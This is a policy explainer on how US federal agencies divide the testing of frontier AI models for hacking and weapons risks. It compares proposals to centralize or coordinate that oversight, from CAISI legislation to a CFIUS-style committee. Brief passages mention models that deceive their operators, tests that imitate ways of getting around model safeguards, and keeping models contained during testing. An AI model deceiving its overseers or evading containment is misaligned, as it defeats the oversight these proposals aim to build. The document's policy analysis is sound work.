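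Another problem is shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to pick up the slack. This can happen with agencies because, unlike engines, they know about each other. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that giving two agencies the same job most often leads one to leave it to the other. But if the testers' errors were otherwise independent, shirking would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of having extra testers. In the example above, each of the three would have to miss about 58% of dangers, instead of 20%, for the group to do no better than one careful tester (0.58³ ≈ 0.2).

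A third problem with divided responsibility is overconfidence. In January 1986, managers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters first supported postponing the launch of Challenger because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle exploded. An AI company might likewise release a riskier model because the government has also tested it, even though both sets of tests have the same weakness.

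Sagan's critics mostly accept that these problems exist but question how large they are. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) calls the argument a warning and notes that there is no public data on how strong the effects are. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed one assumption so that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then never collapsed and became much more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version. Larger groups can also make each member more useful, for instance by letting guards work in pairs so that a single traitor can do less harm.

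Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that keeps adding guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Shared errors could make the extra guards backfire. An earlier version found that shirking mainly wasted effort and made shared errors worse, while overconfidence was harmless by itself but left the site more vulnerable to shared errors. The simulation was built largely on Sagan's hypotheses, so it tests his logic but provides little evidence about real guards.

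When agencies test AI models for hacking ability, shared errors look like the bigger worry because the agencies are building a common benchmark. Shirking is more likely in biology testing, because each agency can easily assume that a better-qualified one is doing it.

### What happened in biodefense

Federal biodefense, which covers natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks, has had similar problems for much longer. In 2019, GAO said the agencies coordinating research on synthetic biology still needed to agree on their roles and goals. It also told DHS to write a strategy for integrating its scattered chemical-defense programs. Seven years later, Congress divided the work of DHS's weapons-of-mass-destruction office among seven parts of the department.

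Unlike biological testing of AI models, biodefense has a clear lead agency. HHS leads federal preparation for public-health emergencies, but the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025) quotes GAO's finding that poor leadership by HHS "hindered the nation's response to the COVID-19 pandemic", the 2022 mpox outbreak and several earlier emergencies. Putting one agency in charge makes it easier to tell who is responsible for failures, but it doesn't ensure that the agency leads well.

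Coordination can also break down inside a single department. HHS runs one program to help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies and another to help local health care systems do the same. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that HHS has no formal way to coordinate the two, such as a written agreement, a working group or joint exercises. HHS had such arrangements before 2020. Similarly, federal agencies' formal duty to share the results of their AI model tests with CAISI ended in June 2026, along with Biden's memorandum.

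The comparison with biodefense is limited because auditors look for faults and can't show how a single biodefense agency would have handled COVID-19. Officials can also sort out their roles partway through a pandemic, though only after terrible harm, whereas a model can't be recalled even a day after its weights are published. Unclear roles are therefore probably even more dangerous for AI than GAO's biodefense findings suggest.

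### Which harms come from division

One way to separate the effects of divided responsibility from other causes of weak oversight is to imagine a single agency with the current agencies' combined staff, money and legal powers, and consider which problems would remain.

| Problem | Would one agency fix it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to judge an alarming biology result | Mostly | Division |
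| Testers have no general duty to share results | Mostly | Division |
| Developers get conflicting signals | Partly | Division and unpublished standards |
| Too few expert testers | Partly | Staff losses and small budgets |
| Cleared testers can't explain findings to uncleared ones | Slightly | Secrecy rules |
| Developers can decline a test | No | Lack of law |
| No clear power to delay a domestic release | No | Lack of law |
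| Outsiders can't tell which office made a mistake | Slightly | Lack of openness |

The first two problems are the real drawbacks of dividing responsibility, and they are serious. They are also the easiest to fix, because a president could appoint someone to judge the results and could order agencies to share them, without merging any agencies.

Merging the agencies would only partly solve the problems of staffing and conflicting signals. A merged agency could put its experts on one team, but it wouldn't bring back the people CISA has lost or increase CAISI's small budget. A published standard would probably do more than a merger to make decisions consistent.

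Reorganization would not fix the lack of law, because combining agencies that have no clear authority over a domestic release would not give them that authority. It would also do little for openness, since one agency can keep information secret at least as easily as ten can.

Merging the two groups that can test a model's hacking ability into one office with one benchmark would also have a drawback that the table leaves out, which is that the government would lose its second opinion on hacking. Hacking is the threat on which it has the best chance of getting a second opinion, and one of the two groups has no interest in using the flaws it finds.

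## What other arrangements have been proposed?

Members of Congress, AI companies and think tanks have proposed five main alternatives. Congress could make CAISI the civilian lead by law, give testing to DOE, create a new department, or set up a committee of agencies with a chair and deadlines. The president could also leave NSA in charge and add outside checks. None was in force by early December 2026. Under most of them, the government would test more models, but the developer would still decide whether to release a model that did badly in testing.

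### How four senators framed the choice in 2024

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing extreme harm from AI-enabled biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. They proposed that a federal body oversee the most powerful models and license their release. This body could be a committee of agencies like the one that reviews foreign investment, an existing department (Commerce or Energy), or a new agency.

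The senators initially left the choice open. In December, they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired within weeks, when that Congress ended.

Most later proposals use one of the three options the paper listed. The main option it left out was making NSA the lead agency, which President Trump came closest to choosing in 2026.

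### CAISI as the civilian lead

The most detailed case for CAISI is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen the center before expanding its duties. CAISI would get permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Its director would report to a cabinet-level official, and the national-security and science agencies would have to lend it staff and data.

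Once CAISI was ready, developers of the most capable models would need an evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide what to do, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier models that had not been properly evaluated, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

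OpenAI's main argument in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* is that no state can fully match the technical skill and access that testing for national-security risks requires. The company also points out that both Biden and Trump have supported CAISI.

On June 25, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a more modest version, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep agreements with developers voluntary and give the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The center could run both classified and unclassified tests, which could cover hacking and CBRN threats.

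The director would have to consult the White House science office, the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, and the intelligence agencies. HHS is not on the list, although the director could add it. This requirement is also much weaker than OpenAI's proposal, because an agency could give its opinion and still refuse to lend staff.

Another provision would give the director a seat in any White House process on AI policy and allow the director to send findings straight to the National Security Council. The director could therefore report an alarming biology result directly to the council, though no one there would have to act on it. A further provision would bar any government from using information that a company gave the center as a basis for regulating that company's related activities. It is unclear whether this would cover the results of CAISI's own tests. If it did, BIS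 might be unable to base an export control on them.

The center's funding is also unsettled. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the current budget, and let the center hire 15 experts at special pay rates. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

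The obvious objection is that a tester who can't stop a release has little effect on a developer determined to go ahead. OpenAI has an interest in the question because it would be one of the companies deciding whether to release a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a frontier developer was offering a full framework while the federal government was still looking for one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and would let the government "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

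Part of OpenAI's reply is that publicity would help deter companies from releasing dangerous models. Few would want to publish a federal finding that their model helps people make nerve gas while announcing its release. The company also argues that a new institution should earn credibility before it takes on more powers, and it leaves room for CAISI to get them later. This is a good argument for adding powers gradually, but a less convincing reason to rule out blocking releases.

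The time limit is a bigger weakness. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI can evaluate three models at once and six developers each submit one in the same month, three might be released untested. The rule protects companies from agency delays, but it also lets Congress undermine the requirement by underfunding CAISI.

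### A testing program in the Energy Department

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require the Secretary of Energy to start a testing program within 90 days for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was also Biden's general threshold for reporting.

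Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, weights and training data. DOE would run classified tests, imitate attackers' methods of getting around safeguards, and give each company a formal report. A developer that refused to participate could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The senators present this as a way to get facts before writing permanent rules. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) describes the risks of AI as "unchecked and underreported" and promises "real transparency". DOE would have 360 days to recommend a lasting system of oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

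DOE is well equipped to test for weapons risks, but the program would also cover harms that a weapons laboratory has no particular skill in predicting, such as unemployment. The program's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes models that deceive their operators, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market.

The bill also sets no standard that a model must meet before release. A developer complies by taking part in testing and supplying what DOE asks for, so it could release a model the day after receiving a terrible report. Despite its large fines, the bill gives the government no more control over a dangerous model than OpenAI's plan does. But it would let the government examine such a model more reliably, because testing would not depend on the developer's goodwill or on DOE meeting a deadline.

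The computing threshold could also become outdated. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the program would not cover it until the definition changed. DOE could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it, and the president would normally have to sign the resolution.

The best argument against putting the program in DOE is that the department has a conflict of interest over its Genesis Mission partners. The bill partly addresses this by calling for independent outside assessments where feasible and by treating DOE as a temporary home. When the senators introduced the bill, the White House had a broader objection, that regulation could hold back innovation and help China compete, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). A year later the White House was restricting models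 itself, so that objection now has less force against testing than against regulation in general.

### NSA with outside checks

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed keeping the system in Executive Order 14409 but fixing two parts of it. The federation reads the order as letting the NSA Director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes.

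Its remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit organizations that do long-term technical work for a government sponsor. It names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

The Defense Department would designate some of them as assessors, but cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the federal program in which outside assessors check cloud services before the government authorizes them.

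After consulting NSA and CISA, NIST would also publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organization does. A company that runs part of the power grid, for example, could then check whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to favor their friends.

The federation concedes that another step takes time and money, but says these centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

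The assessor needs to be independent of NSA as well as of developers, because the proposal is meant to check NSA. But all four centers work for the Defense Department, to which NSA belongs, and NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. An assessor is unlikely to be tough on the agency that renews its contract. Choosing Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would help, because they have other sponsors within the department. CAISI would be more independent still, though it has far fewer people.

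The proposal would also leave one of the industry's main complaints unresolved. In June the Foundation for American Innovation argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. The federation's criteria would set out how a utility could get early access to a model, but not when the developer could release it.

This is probably the easiest of the five designs to adopt, though it covers only hacking. Trump could adopt it by amending his order, and NIST could publish criteria within months.

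### A new department

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would create a cabinet-level agency with its own board of scientific advisers. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorized hacking, and enforce a ban on superintelligence. Advanced AI development would pause until the agency was running and had clear rules.

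Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

The case for a new department is that every existing agency puts another job first. NSA seeks intelligence, DOE seeks scientific partners, and Commerce tries to increase American companies' sales. A department with only one mission would not have competing priorities. It could also monitor a model during training, whereas under most other proposals oversight would begin only when a company is about to release the model.

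But new departments take a long time to work well. Congress created DHS in 2002 by combining 22 agencies. GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk federal programs the next year, and parts of it were still on the list two decades later. A new AI department would need the same few experts that CAISI and NSA are already struggling to hire. It would still need DOE to test models for nuclear risks, unless Congress also moved DOE's weapons scientists to the new department.

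The bill's sponsors would use the pause to address the three years the department needs to get started, since that delay matters much less if nobody can develop more advanced models in the meantime. This makes the plan coherent but dependent on the pause, which is by far its most controversial part. American law can't stop Chinese developers, and the bill only commits the United States to seek agreements with other countries.

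The definition of superintelligence is also a problem because it includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which today's best models arguably do already. The department's first duty might therefore be to ban products that hundreds of millions of people use, which would be difficult. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the bill would get.

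### A committee with deadlines and a chair

This design is modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975. Congress gave the president the power to block deals in 1988, put the committee into law in 2007 and expanded its reach in 2018. A committee for AI could similarly start under an executive order and get its powers from Congress later.

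CFIUS has nine voting members, including the Treasury, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act and the related rules, a full review works like this:

1. **Filing.** The companies describe the deal to the committee. Filing is usually voluntary, but the law requires it for some deals that involve sensitive technology or foreign governments. Companies that don't file risk having the committee unwind the deal later.
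2. **Assignment.** Treasury chairs the committee and picks another agency to lead the case with it. For a company that supplies nuclear plants, this would probably be DOE.
3. **Review.** The committee has 45 days. The Director of National Intelligence has the first 30 to report on the threat from the buyer. The agencies combine this with the weaknesses of the American business and the likely consequences if someone exploited them.
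4. **Investigation.** If concerns remain, the committee gets another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances.
5. **Conditions.** The lead agencies can negotiate terms, such as keeping foreign owners away from customer data. They then check that the company obeys.
6. **Decision.** The committee clears the deal if no member has an unresolved concern. Otherwise it goes to the president, who has 15 days to allow or prohibit it.

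The process can take 105 days (45 + 45 + 15), or 120 with the extension. The committee normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared unless the companies gave false information or broke the conditions.

Several of these features would suit a model release. If a developer's own trial suggested that its model gave novices real help with biological weapons, the chair would name a co-lead with biological expertise, such as HHS or a DOE laboratory. CAISI would test the model, and the Director of National Intelligence would report on whether any terrorist group was interested. The co-lead would have to combine these findings by a fixed date, a job that no agency has now. The committee could then clear the model on condition that the developer strengthened its biology safeguards, and the co-lead would check that it had.

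CFIUS's 105-day review would be too long for companies that release new models every few weeks, so the limits would have to be closer to the 30 days in Trump's order. Voluntary filing is also riskier for models than for acquisitions. CFIUS can make a buyer sell a business years after the purchase, as it did with the dating app Grindr, but nobody can recall published weights, so developers of the most capable open-weight models would need to file before release.

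The protection after clearance would be valuable to developers. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch and still lost the product three days afterward. But people keep finding new ways around models' safeguards, so the committee would need to be able to reopen a case for serious new evidence. If Congress wrote that exception broadly, developers would have very little protection.

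The biggest objection to a committee is that it can be slow, secretive and political. Companies that run out of time often withdraw and refile, which restarts the review. In Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, the committee's deadlines forced a decision but didn't keep politics out of it. The committee couldn't agree and sent the case to President Biden, who blocked the bid in January 2025. Trump allowed a revised version five months later.

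Supporters can reply that presidents already make these decisions with even fewer rules. The White House had no published procedure or time limit when it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A committee would at least tell the company who was handling its case and when the case would end.

Limited court review is another weak point. Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the president's decision, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that companies must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. The Center for American Progress wants stronger limits on the president's power over AI. It suggests that Congress might let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. These limits would work with almost any of the five designs.

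Export licensing also involves several agencies, but it resolves disagreements differently. Under a 1995 executive order, Commerce sends license applications to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides, and a department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The whole process has a 90-day limit. Commerce can therefore initially overrule a department, whereas a single member of the investment committee can force a case up to the president. Letting the chair decide cases about AI models would be faster, but the choice of chair would matter much more.

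The bill closest to this design is Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from July. It would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, with members from NIST, Commerce, CISA, NSA and Treasury as well as outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The members would elect the chair.

Warner's board would determine which capabilities are dangerous, and NSA would review individual models. Developers would have to give NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. If a company didn't, NIST would notify the Attorney General, who could give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, and then seek fines of at least $100,000 a day. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $100,000 about every five minutes, so a court would have to fine it well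 above the minimum to influence its behavior.

After the 21 days, the developer could release the model regardless of what NSA found, because following NSA's advice would be voluntary. The bill also covers serious risks to public health but doesn't guarantee HHS or DOE a seat on the board, so the board could lack biologists.

### Where the legislation stands

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. It divides the work in more detail than most proposals. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*:

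- CAISI would evaluate models, write voluntary standards and license private auditors, with $100 million a year for three years.
- DOE and NIST would run shared facilities for testing AI, and Commerce would have to prevent duplication with DOE's existing work.
- CISA would give grants to the people who maintain important open-source software.
- The Attorney General could seek fines of up to $1 million a day from developers that broke the rules on publishing and following their safety plans.

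The auditors would check whether a large developer was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. Such audits are useful, but they differ from having a weapons scientist question the model, and a private firm could not easily do the classified part of that testing.

On July 23, seven weeks after the draft, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress. The bill would give the main role to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this official would license the auditors and receive reports of serious incidents, while the Attorney General and participating states would enforce the law.

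Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on safety plans, auditors' conflicts of interest and much else. The drafting would be easy to fix, but an official with that much to do also needs staff and a budget. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained during tests. The bill has not become law.

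Congress often puts measures like these into the annual defense bill because it passes one almost every year. The 2018 laws on export controls and foreign investment both passed this way, as did the law behind NSA's AI Security Center. The defense law for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses, but did not change who is responsible for testing commercial models for danger to the public.

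Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been more specific about which powers the government should have than about which agencies should hold them. His letter of November 30 calls for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes five kinds of regulation in the letter but mentions no agency to run them. Anthropic's earlier framework likewise would require companies to report security details to an unnamed "designated agency".

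The pending bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation but will need a bill that can survive a presidential veto. This favors the CAISI bill, which already has a committee's unanimous support and gives no one power over companies. A new department looks very unlikely before 2029.

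### The designs side by side

The table includes the main variants of each design. "Decides" means deciding whether the public gets the model.

| Design | Measures | Judges the danger | Decides | Enforces | Threats covered | Needs Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in law (House bill) | CAISI | CAISI, after consulting other agencies | Developer | Nobody | Cyber and CBRN | Yes, to make it permanent |
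| CAISI with required tests (OpenAI) | CAISI | CAISI | Developer | Not specified | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, AI that improves itself | Yes |
| DOE program (Hawley and Blumenthal) | DOE | DOE, which reports to Congress | Developer, if it takes part in testing | Fines for not taking part | Weapons, infrastructure, loss of control, jobs, civil liberties | Yes |
| NSA with outside checks (Federation of American Scientists) | Defense-funded research centers | NSA Director | Developer | Nobody | Cyber | No |
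| New department (Sanders and Casar) | The department | The department, with scientific advisers | The department, within a ban set by law | The department and the courts | All dangerous capabilities, above all superintelligence | Yes |
| Committee modeled on CFIUS | CAISI and the co-lead agency | The committee | The committee, or the president if it disagrees | The co-lead agency and the courts | Whatever Congress lists | Yes, for power over a release |
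| Risk board (Warner) | NSA | The board sets criteria; NSA advises on each model | Developer, after 21 days | Attorney General | National security, economic security, public health and safety | Yes |
| Licensed auditors (FRONTIER Act) | Developers, with private auditors checking | Private auditors | Developer | Attorney General and participating states | Catastrophic risks | Yes |
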